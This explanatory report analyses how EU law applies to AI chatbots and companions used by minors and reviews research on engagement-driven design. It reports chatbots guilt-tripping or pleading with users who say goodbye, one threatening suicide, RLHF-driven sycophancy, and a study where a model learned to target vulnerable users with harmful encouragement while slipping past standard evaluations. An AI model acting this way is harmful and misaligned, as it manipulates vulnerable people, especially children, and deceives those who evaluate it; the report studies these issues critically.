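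The Digital Fairness Act is newer still, and neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it by 12 November. Neither appears to have done so since. In February, the Council of the European Union supported action on dark patterns and addictive design in its *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026), but this did not commit governments to the text the Commission later proposed.

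The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this as short for a law that could require companies across the EU to redesign their interfaces. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed on it by the end of 2027, it would not apply until about the end of 2028. The Commission will therefore probably have to decide its cases against TikTok and Meta under the DSA alone.

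## Do the present rules apply to AI chatbots?

Articles 25 and 28 of the DSA, which ban dark patterns and protect minors, apply to online platforms, which are services that spread their users' information to the public. A chatbot answers one person in private. Whether the articles cover it therefore depends largely on the service it is part of, so the same conversation can be covered in one app but not in another.

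The DSA applies differently to a chatbot inside a social network, to ChatGPT, and to a stand-alone AI companion (a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship with its user). The AI Act, consumer law and data protection law can apply to all three, but an authority must prove something different under each law.

### Why a private chat is not a platform

A chatbot's reply goes to one person, not to the public. It is also generated by the company's own model, so it isn't information that a user provided and asked the service to spread, as the definition of an online platform in the text published by the Council of the EU requires. A chatbot company may still be a hosting service, at least for the messages and files that users ask it to store, but that alone would not make Articles 25 and 28 apply to it.

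If a company argues that its chatbot's replies are not users' information, it would find it harder to claim the DSA's liability exemption for a reply that turned out to be illegal. The exemption protects hosting services from liability for what their users provide, and under recital 18 it does not cover information the provider supplies itself.

When a company offers several services, Recital 15 applies each part of the Act only to the services that fall within it. So the rules that cover Meta's two very large social networks don't necessarily cover its chatbot everywhere it appears.

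### A chatbot inside a social network

Meta AI appears in Instagram and Facebook, My AI in Snapchat, and Grok in X. Each chatbot is part of an app that an online platform operates. If Instagram used a misleading button to get children to open Meta AI, Article 25 could apply to the button as it would to any other, subject to the exception for practices covered by consumer and data protection law.

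It is less certain that Article 25 covers what the chatbot writes. The Act defines an online interface as any software, which favours covering this text. But the ban concerns how a provider designs, organises or operates the interface, and a company could argue that nobody designed a sentence the model produced on the spot. A regulator could reply that the company chose the training and instructions that make such sentences likely. That reply is more convincing for a pattern that recurs in thousands of conversations than for a single odd remark.

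Article 28 is easier to apply, because it requires the host to keep minors safe on its service, whatever the source of the risk. In the Article 28 guidelines, the European Commission mentions chatbots and companions among the features that can worsen existing risks to minors or create new ones. Besides leaving chatbots off until a child chooses to use them, it wants platforms to:

- assess the risks to minors before making an AI feature available;
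- make the feature easy to turn off, and let both minors and their guardians opt out;
- avoid displaying a chatbot prominently, suggesting it as a contact or listing it among the child's friends;
- warn the child, throughout the conversation, that this differs from talking to a person and that the answers may be wrong;
- keep the chatbot from steering minors towards purchases or commercial content.

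Snapchat's original design for My AI would have done badly against this list. In April 2023, the company gave the chatbot to all its users, pinned it to the top of the chat list, above the user's friends, and let only paying subscribers remove it. The guidelines came two years later and are not binding, but a platform that did the same today would have to explain how else it protected children.

WhatsApp is a harder case because only its Channels feature counts as a platform. A teenager who opens Meta AI from a list of private chats isn't using Channels, so Meta could rely on recital 15 to argue that Articles 25 and 28 do not apply to that use. On Instagram, Meta AI would be much harder to separate from the platform.

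#### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to alter photos of real people, including by undressing children, with a short written request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, a figure it takes from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

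The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main issues. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including risks to physical and mental well-being. The other is whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching Grok's functions. The TikTok Lite case also involved this duty.

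PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) as the provisions at issue, but not Articles 25 or 28. The Commission is treating Grok as a source of systemic risk on a very large platform, as it did with infinite scroll on TikTok and Instagram.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Article 34 covers a service and its "related systems", and Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system. If so, X should have assessed all of them. X could object that Grok is a separate product with its own app. That objection is weak for the version that answers people in X's public threads, but stronger for the stand-alone app. The Commission's case concerns only the Grok functions deployed in X.

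The reports also show that a self-assessment can achieve little if the company frames the risk narrowly. According to Vergnolle, X discussed protecting minors mostly in terms of age assurance and access to the platform. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk.

Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December 2026. A finding that X should have assessed Grok would also matter for Meta AI and My AI, because their hosts are very large platforms too. It would be less relevant to chatbots that hold a user's attention, because most of the case is about illegal images that spread in public. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every evening may never see anything illegal.

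An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week, and Vergnolle wonders whether new rules are better than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. That doubt is reasonable for X, which Articles 34 and 35 already cover. But those articles never applied to small stand-alone apps that undress people in photos, so a specific ban fills a gap there.

### ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025, well above the threshold, but it was unclear which category the service belonged to. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper from that period, reflects this uncertainty in its title.

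A Commission source explained the reasoning in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The source said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites on request, and that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The legal definition allows this reading because a search engine must let people search, in principle, all websites, but can return the results "in any format", which can include a paragraph of prose.

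ChatGPT's designation makes OpenAI subject to the systemic risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, and the company has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with the Irish regulator.

The designation does not trigger Articles 25 and 28, which apply only to platforms. If ChatGPT made a child click through six screens and showed them a crying mascot before they could delete their account, the DSA's ban on dark patterns would not apply, although consumer law might.

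The designation also affects advertising. A few weeks before it, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the company must now cover its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish an archive of its ads. But the DSA's ban on showing minors ads based on profiling is in Article 28(2), so it does not apply to search engines. OpenAI could still breach the GDPR with such ads, or could have to drop them to reduce systemic risk.

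#### Does the designation cover the conversation?

By September 2026, ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users, and that many conversations involve no web search. For this reason, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

Articles 34 and 35 clearly cover the risks when a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT to find the last bus home and it searches the web. The legal position is unsettled when the same teenager then talks to it for two hours about being lonely and it answers from the model alone, even though this conversation is more likely to raise concerns about dependence.

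One way to include the chat function is to treat it as a "related system" under Article 34, as Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest. The two functions share an interface and a model, and a user may not notice the switch from one to the other. OpenAI could answer that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, so a designation need not cover everything in an app. The comparison is imperfect because Snapchat's users can easily tell a private message from a public post.

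The European Commission has not committed to a position. When it announced the designation, it said it would gain powers to examine the functionalities behind the service and "where applicable, any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine think that even if the chat function does not qualify, Article 34 allows the Commission to examine the design of the underlying model, including its training data and how it ranks answers, because that design affects the search results.

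OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a risk of dependence. Civil society groups have documented chatbots that can foster emotional dependency among minors, and the first EU report on systemic risks under the DSA recorded their warnings, according to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms*. The designation should help test such claims, since approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data on systemic risks. Whether that includes data on conversations without a search depends on the same unsettled question.

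An assistant whose search function had fewer than 45 million EU users would have none of these extra duties, even if children used it in the same way.

### A stand-alone companion app

The simplest companion app gives each user one character, which nobody else can see. Such an app is not an online platform, so Articles 25 and 28 do not apply to it. It is not a search engine either, so the Commission could not designate it as one, however many users it had.

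Many companion apps also let users share what they make. Character.AI, for example, grew around characters that its users created and could make public. Suppose a 17-year-old writes a character called Max, with a backstory and instructions on how to behave, and publishes it in the app's directory. The app is then acting as an online platform, because it stores information that a user provided and makes it available to anyone at that user's request.

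The company might reply that the directory is only a minor feature of a chat service, like the comments section of a newspaper. The exception for minor features applies only if the feature cannot be used without the main service for objective technical reasons, and if its integration is not a way around the rules. The company's argument would be hard to defend if most conversations on the app are with characters that other users published. A small gallery where a few users post excerpts from their chats is a better candidate for the exception.

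Even if the directory makes the app a platform, the company could rely on recital 15 again and argue that Articles 25 and 28 cover the directory but not the private conversation with Max. The best counterargument is that people use the published character by talking to it, just as they use YouTube by watching videos, and YouTube does not become a private service because each viewer watches alone. But everyone who opens a YouTube video sees the same video, whereas the model writes a new reply for each person who talks to Max. A court could reasonably decide this either way.

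A companion app's maker may also be small enough to be exempt from Articles 25 and 28, even if the app reaches many teenagers. The KIDS Act would add specific duties for chatbots, but for now the authorities must rely on other laws for many of these apps.

### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they are part of a platform. Its first bans have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Two of the bans are relevant to chatbots that hold a user's attention.

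**Article 5(1)(a)** prohibits manipulation. Imagine a companion that tells a 16-year-old, whenever they try to say goodnight at 11 p.m., that it is frightened of being alone. The teenager usually stays until 2 a.m. An authority would have to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The pretended fear is a good candidate. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation, but the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, from February 2025, accept that a system can pick up such techniques in training without anyone planning it.
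2. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting the teenager's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It causes the teenager to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A test that removed the plea for half of the users could show whether they left earlier.
4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the teenager or someone else.

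Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must again show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't need to identify a manipulative technique or a particular decision. This makes (b) the more natural basis for a case about children. Loneliness is not on the list, so it is debatable whether the ban could protect an isolated adult.

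#### How much harm is significant?

The fourth element is the main obstacle because, unlike Article 28 of the DSA, the AI Act requires that significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely.

The 2025 guidelines interpret harm fairly broadly. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and smaller harms can add up over time. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally attached and encourages addiction-like behaviour, in some cases leading to suicidal behaviour. As a counterexample, they describe a therapeutic chatbot that helps people stop smoking, whose influence is not significantly harmful just because quitting is uncomfortable.

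The 16-year-old's case falls between these examples. Losing three hours' sleep once would not be enough, but losing them every school night for months, with falling grades and signs of depression, might be. The company could respond that unhappy teenagers are more likely to stay up talking to a chatbot, and research on social media has the same difficulty separating cause from effect. Because likely harm is sufficient, the authority need not wait for harm to occur, but it would still need good evidence that this design creates the risk.

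In its Article 28 guidelines, the European Commission warns that a chatbot that steers children towards purchases could breach the ban in Article 5(1)(b) if it exploits their vulnerability and is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission adds that platforms' measures should go beyond what is needed to comply with the ban.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act is much easier to enforce. It requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Disclosure corrects one false belief, but a child can know that a companion chatbot is software and still find it hard to leave.

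### Consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) covers any trader dealing with consumers, so it applies to a companion app whether or not the app is a platform. The dispute over which law takes precedence arises only where Article 25 of the DSA also applies.

An authority would still have to show that the chatbot's conduct is a commercial practice, meaning it is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. The connection is obvious in a companion chatbot's message such as "Subscribe and I'll remember you tomorrow". If the message is only "Please stay", the company could argue that it is part of the conversation the user came for. The Commission's non-binding view that continuing to scroll can be a transactional decision would help the authority.

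Two items on the UCPD's blacklist could apply when a chatbot sells something. Traders may not directly urge children to buy advertised products, one of the rules Epic Games broke in Fortnite. They also may not create the impression that they are acting for non-commercial reasons. A companion chatbot that recommends a paid upgrade "as your friend" arguably creates that impression, although the company would answer that everyone knows who sells the upgrade.

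### Data protection law and Replika

The clearest action against a companion app in the EU so far came from a data protection authority. Replika, made by the US company Luka, offers a customisable virtual friend or partner. In February 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It did not block users who said they were minors, and some of its replies were unsuitable for children.

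In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data or adequately explained the processing. Luka also had no age checks in February 2023, although it claimed to exclude minors, and the Garante still found flaws in the checks Luka introduced later. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

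The Garante was concerned about Replika's effects on children and emotionally fragile people, but it did not have to prove that the app manipulated anyone. As in the case on TikTok's privacy pop-ups, the GDPR offered more definite requirements. The disadvantage is that the remedy addresses only the breach, so a company could fix its legal basis, privacy notice and age checks and then offer adults the same companion.

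The GDPR's principle of fair processing might go further. The European Data Protection Board used it against two TikTok screens that were not neutral. An authority could try the same argument against a companion chatbot that coaxes teenagers into revealing secrets, though the Replika decision did not test this.

In the same case, the Garante stopped the processing quickly with an urgent order but took more than two years to impose a fine.

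### The three products compared

| Law | Chatbot inside a social network | ChatGPT | Stand-alone companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 25 and 28 | **Settled:** they bind the host, unless it is a small firm. **Argued:** whether Article 25 covers the chatbot's own words | **Settled in practice:** the Commission treats it as a search engine, so they do not apply | **Settled:** they do not apply to a purely private app. **Argued:** whether public characters bring in the conversations too |
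| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | **Settled:** they bind very large hosts. **Argued:** which versions of a chatbot count, as in the Grok case | **Settled:** they cover search, with compliance due by January 2027. **Argued:** whether they cover chats without a search | **Settled:** they do not apply unless the app is a platform that the Commission has designated |
| AI Act, Article 5 | **Settled:** it applies. **Argued:** when harm is significant | The same | The same; the 2025 guidelines use a companion app as an example |
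| UCPD | **Settled:** it covers sales to consumers. **Argued:** whether it covers pleas to keep talking, and how it fits with Article 25 | **Settled:** it covers sales. **Argued:** whether it covers pleas to keep talking | The same as for ChatGPT, unless the app is also a platform |
| GDPR | **Settled:** it applies to users' data. **Argued:** whether unfair processing includes emotional pressure | The same | The same; the Garante fined Replika's maker over its legal basis, privacy information and age checks |

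## What does manipulative design look like in a chatbot?

A designer decides where to put a "delete account" button and can explain the choice afterwards, but nobody chooses most of a chatbot's sentences in that way. The company chooses the training data, the feedback that adjusts the model, the instructions the model receives and features such as memory, which together produce the wording of each reply. If a companion chatbot answers "goodnight" with "Please don't leave me", someone may have written that behaviour into its instructions, or it may have come from training that favoured replies people responded to.

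### How training can produce clinging

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, has described a simple system of this kind. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, built it in three steps:

1. They labelled old replies automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it.
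2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict that label.
3. For each new message, the chatbot generated several possible replies (four in some tests), and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

This could change how a chatbot says goodbye. A user who reads "Sleep well!" usually closes the app, so the reply counts as a failure. "Wait, can I tell you something first?" often gets an answer, so it counts as a success. The labels don't record whether the user wanted to go to bed. If one draft in ten tries to delay the user like this, and the reward model always ranks such drafts first, about 34% of sets of four drafts will contain at least one. The share of goodbyes that try to delay the user would then rise from 10% to 34%, even though nobody asked for them.

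In tests on the live app, the system made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. Those figures measure engagement and don't show how often the replies discouraged users from leaving.

Many companies instead use feedback to change the model itself, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses why this can increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

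The same formula applies to clinging replies. Suppose again that 10% of a chatbot's replies to a goodbye are clinging, and that these score one point higher than plain ones. With β at 1, their share rises to 23%, and with β at 3 it rises to 69%. If the people giving feedback preferred plain replies, clinging ones would score lower and training would make them rarer.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. The 1,604 participants in its experiments rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

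### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

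*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT even though the team responsible for its tone thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going. That version had done best in A/B tests, where users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

It would be hard to show that OpenAI intended its model to flatter users, but it did want people to return, and it chose the version that brought them back. If the law required intent, there could be a long argument about which of these aims counts. Recital 67's phrase "on purpose or in effect" largely avoids that argument where Article 25 of the DSA applies, for example to a chatbot inside a social network. The test results and the staff's doubts would still be relevant to fault, as Twitter's internal warnings were in the X case.

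Testing a chatbot on average users may also miss the people it affects most. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them and encourage them, for instance, to use drugs, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. The vulnerable users were described as gullible or over-dependent, which made them fairly easy to identify, so the effect may be weaker with real people. Still, a company whose users are mostly adults would be unwise to rely on an average score to show that its chatbot is safe for 13-year-olds.

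### Familiar patterns in conversation

Several designs from apps and websites have a conversational counterpart:

| Familiar pattern | Counterpart in a chatbot | What makes it harder to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A "delete account" button several menus down | Guilt or pleading when the user says goodbye | The exit works, and the pressure is purely social |
| Push notifications | An unprompted "I was thinking about you" | The message looks like one from a friend |
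| Autoplay | A question or offer at the end of every answer | Many follow-up questions are useful |
| Streaks | A remembered relationship that the user would lose by leaving | Memory also makes the chatbot more helpful |
| Disguised advertising | A product recommendation within an answer | No banner or frame separates the advert from the advice |

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, give the most detailed recent account of the first row. They interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into continuing, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to look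 after a relationship. They recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that such replies occur but not how often.

Unprompted messages have a precedent in dating apps. Chen and Hiniker recall that Match Group used notifications such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions, and later came under a permanent US Federal Trade Commission order on deceptive practices. A companion app can send such messages with no other person involved. "I was thinking about you" is false if nothing was thinking about the user, but many users know that and may enjoy the message anyway.

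Follow-up questions at the end of an answer are easier to count. Kaun (2026), presenting tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported follow-up prompts in 99% of tests with GPT-5, against 9% with the earlier GPT-4 model. The tests covered subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, where asking a distressed teenager a question could be the right thing to do, so what the question offers matters more than the percentage. "Is there an adult you can talk to?" could lead a teenager to help, while "Shall I write you a stricter diet plan?" could worsen an eating disorder, though both keep the conversation going.

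Unlike a streak, which is only a number, a relationship that a chatbot remembers can have real value. A child who leaves a companion after a year loses something that appears to know them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, describes distress when an app changed its chatbot's memory or became unavailable. The same accounts describe memory as part of what made the companion supportive.

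Product recommendations may be the hardest manipulative pattern for a child to notice. If a 14-year-old asks for a good revision app and the chatbot recommends its owner's product, the answer reads like any other advice. Consumer law already restricts hidden advertising, but the child, and perhaps the regulator, would need to know whether someone paid for the recommendation or the model tends to recommend that brand anyway.

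### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence on chatbots trying to keep users from leaving comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). The study used GPT-4o to write the user's side of conversations with six companion apps, sent a goodbye after four exchanges, and recorded the reply. It repeated this 200 times for each app.

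The replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. Chai had openly optimised for engagement two years earlier, so its low rate suggests that a company's training methods may not reliably predict how manipulative its chatbot is.

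About a third of the replies counted in the 37% were mild ones like "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. Without those, the average would be about 25%. The remaining replies included claims that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, and role-play in which it physically stopped the user from leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message as instructed, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

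| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

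In the paper, manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times (the averages for messages imply nearly 16). The increase is so large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. The most effective reply kept people for another 82 seconds, which is not harmful in itself. It could matter more to a teenager who gets a similar reply every night, but the experiment covered only one goodbye.

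Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger contributed to the extra messages after each of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite. These findings come closer to evidence of impaired choice than an increase in time alone would.

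A further experiment with 1,137 adults suggests that regulators shouldn't wait for complaints. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. Replies in which the chatbot claimed to need the user or pretended to restrain them annoyed people much more than the hint did and kept them chatting for less time, so a company that removed only the replies users complained about would keep the most effective one.

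Warning users may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design, or manipulative output from a language model, still reported that it influenced them.

### Scoring models, and how quickly the scores age

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbot models on the same 660 prompts, which were intended to provoke six kinds of behaviour. Three of those models judged all the answers, including their own. They found the behaviour each prompt was meant to provoke in 48% of conversations on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%.

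"User retention" appeared in 77% of answers. This category covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Sycophancy appeared in 13% of answers and bias towards the developer's own brand in 29%.

The overall figure is weak evidence that manipulation is common, although later papers, including *AI Watchdog*, cite it that way. The prompts were designed to provoke manipulation, and ordinary users rarely write such prompts. The average also includes "harmful generation", such as helping with misinformation, which few people would call a dark pattern. The benchmark covered only single answers, so its "user retention" results do not show that any user stayed longer.

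Using models as judges adds another source of error. Kran and colleagues found that the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the GPT and Claude judges did. Human experts reviewed the samples, which helps, but a small difference between two companies' scores could still reflect the judge's bias.

All 14 models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3, are also old. Companies have replaced them several times since, so the scores are weak evidence of how a chatbot that a child uses in December 2026 behaves. The audit of companion apps may also be out of date, because their makers may have changed the models since 2025. Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that clinging has not been limited to the apps in that audit, though some of their participants described relationships that had already ended.

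Some newer work examines longer conversations. *AI Watchdog* describes ImpactBench, which simulates exchanges over many turns and estimates their effect on the person. It also describes a project with more than 157,000 simulated turns that found failures linked to depression, addiction and suicide. Long simulations suit a problem that builds up gradually, but a simulated teenager may not respond as a real one would.

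Real conversations are better than DarkBench for measuring how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's 2026 figures for its chatbot Claude, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, cover conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, though Anthropic was assessing its own product. There appear to be no published scores comparing clinging across the main chatbots of late 2026.

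### What a month with a chatbot does to people

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial, with 981 adults who used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to different kinds of conversation topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

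This finding doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. The researchers assigned the voices and topics at random but not the time people spent, so people who were having a bad month may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

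The expressive voice was associated with less emotional dependence than text for the same amount of use, contrary to what critics of human-like design might expect. But the advantages of voice shrank among heavy users.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later British trial that randomised the chatbot's warmth. The researchers altered the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. They assigned 2,028 adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

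At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet the warmer versions left people six points sadder when conversations ended and about six points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

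This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment. It also shows why first impressions are a poor basis for training, since a company relying on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people would like the warm version a month later. But warmth had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health, so attachment alone is not proof of harm.

The trial complicates the comparison between memory and streaks. The researchers also randomized whether each participant's chatbot could use their previous chats. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. Four weeks of short conversations may be too little for a shared history to matter, so this doesn't contradict the teenagers' accounts of distress, but it means the case against memory rests mostly on such accounts for now.

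### How many minors use chatbots for company?

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* is the source of the most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters" but also counted tools such as ChatGPT. A teenager who had only asked ChatGPT for help with an essay might therefore have answered yes.

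Questions about what teenagers do with chatbots give much lower numbers. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used one for casual conversation, and 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). These are probably the best available figures for companionship, but they include teenagers who tried it only once.

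General use is far more common. Pew's survey of 1,458 teenagers found that 64% had used a chatbot and more than a quarter did so daily (Scientific American, *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*). Common Sense Media's *Inaugural Annual Study on AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a newer survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 86% used AI of any kind and nearly a quarter used it every day.

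A larger European survey, EU Kids Online's *European children's use and understanding of generative AI* (2026), draws on 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. It covers generative AI as a whole, so it is not a direct substitute for a count of children who use chatbots as companions, and the American percentages may not apply to the EU.

### The case for comfort

Some people benefit from these conversations. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the clinging goodbyes, cite their earlier work showing that companions can reduce loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. In the British trial, warmer versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better mental health. Participants came from the general population, so the results may not apply to someone who has nobody else to talk to.

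In the Reddit accounts, teenagers describe practising difficult conversations, exploring their identity and disclosing problems, but also constantly seeking reassurance and encountering unwanted sexual role-play. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, identifies a real opportunity for teenagers who are anxious, isolated or without a trusted adult. Those teenagers may also be the most likely to become dependent. If a boy who hasn't told anyone that he is being bullied tells a chatbot, that could help him to tell a teacher later, or it could lead him to put off doing so.

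Evidence from adults is mixed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports a survey in which attachment to a chatbot was associated with higher well-being but a less clear sense of self. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites experiments in which prolonged exposure to flattering AI made people less satisfied with their real social lives and less inclined to seek advice from friends and family.

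Individual cases can also be severe even when average effects are small. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. One user who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager. The chatbot had at times discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts. Such cases don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI's own analysis found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

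The benefits of a companion chatbot don't obviously depend on pressuring users to stay. Flourish offered emotional support and didn't pressure users to stay in any of 200 tests. In the goodbye experiment, the hint that kept people chatting longest did not increase their enjoyment. A chatbot could offer a lonely 15-year-old support at 10 p.m. and say goodnight at 11 without trying to prolong the conversation.

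## How would the proposed rules for AI companions work?

Article 14 of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give the EU its first rules written for AI companions. Companies would have to avoid designs that are "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. As worded, a design would breach the article if it was likely to create such dependency, whereas the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation require actual or likely significant harm.

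### Which chatbots Article 14 covers

Article 14 applies to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Replika presumably belongs to the first category and ChatGPT to the second, but many products could fit either. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe companions as chatbots designed for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions", a description that also fits a general assistant with a warm tone and a good memory.

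The boundary between companions and assistants has little legal significance because the same duties apply to both, as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* This seems sensible, because if the duties covered only companions, a company could avoid them just by renaming its virtual girlfriend an assistant.

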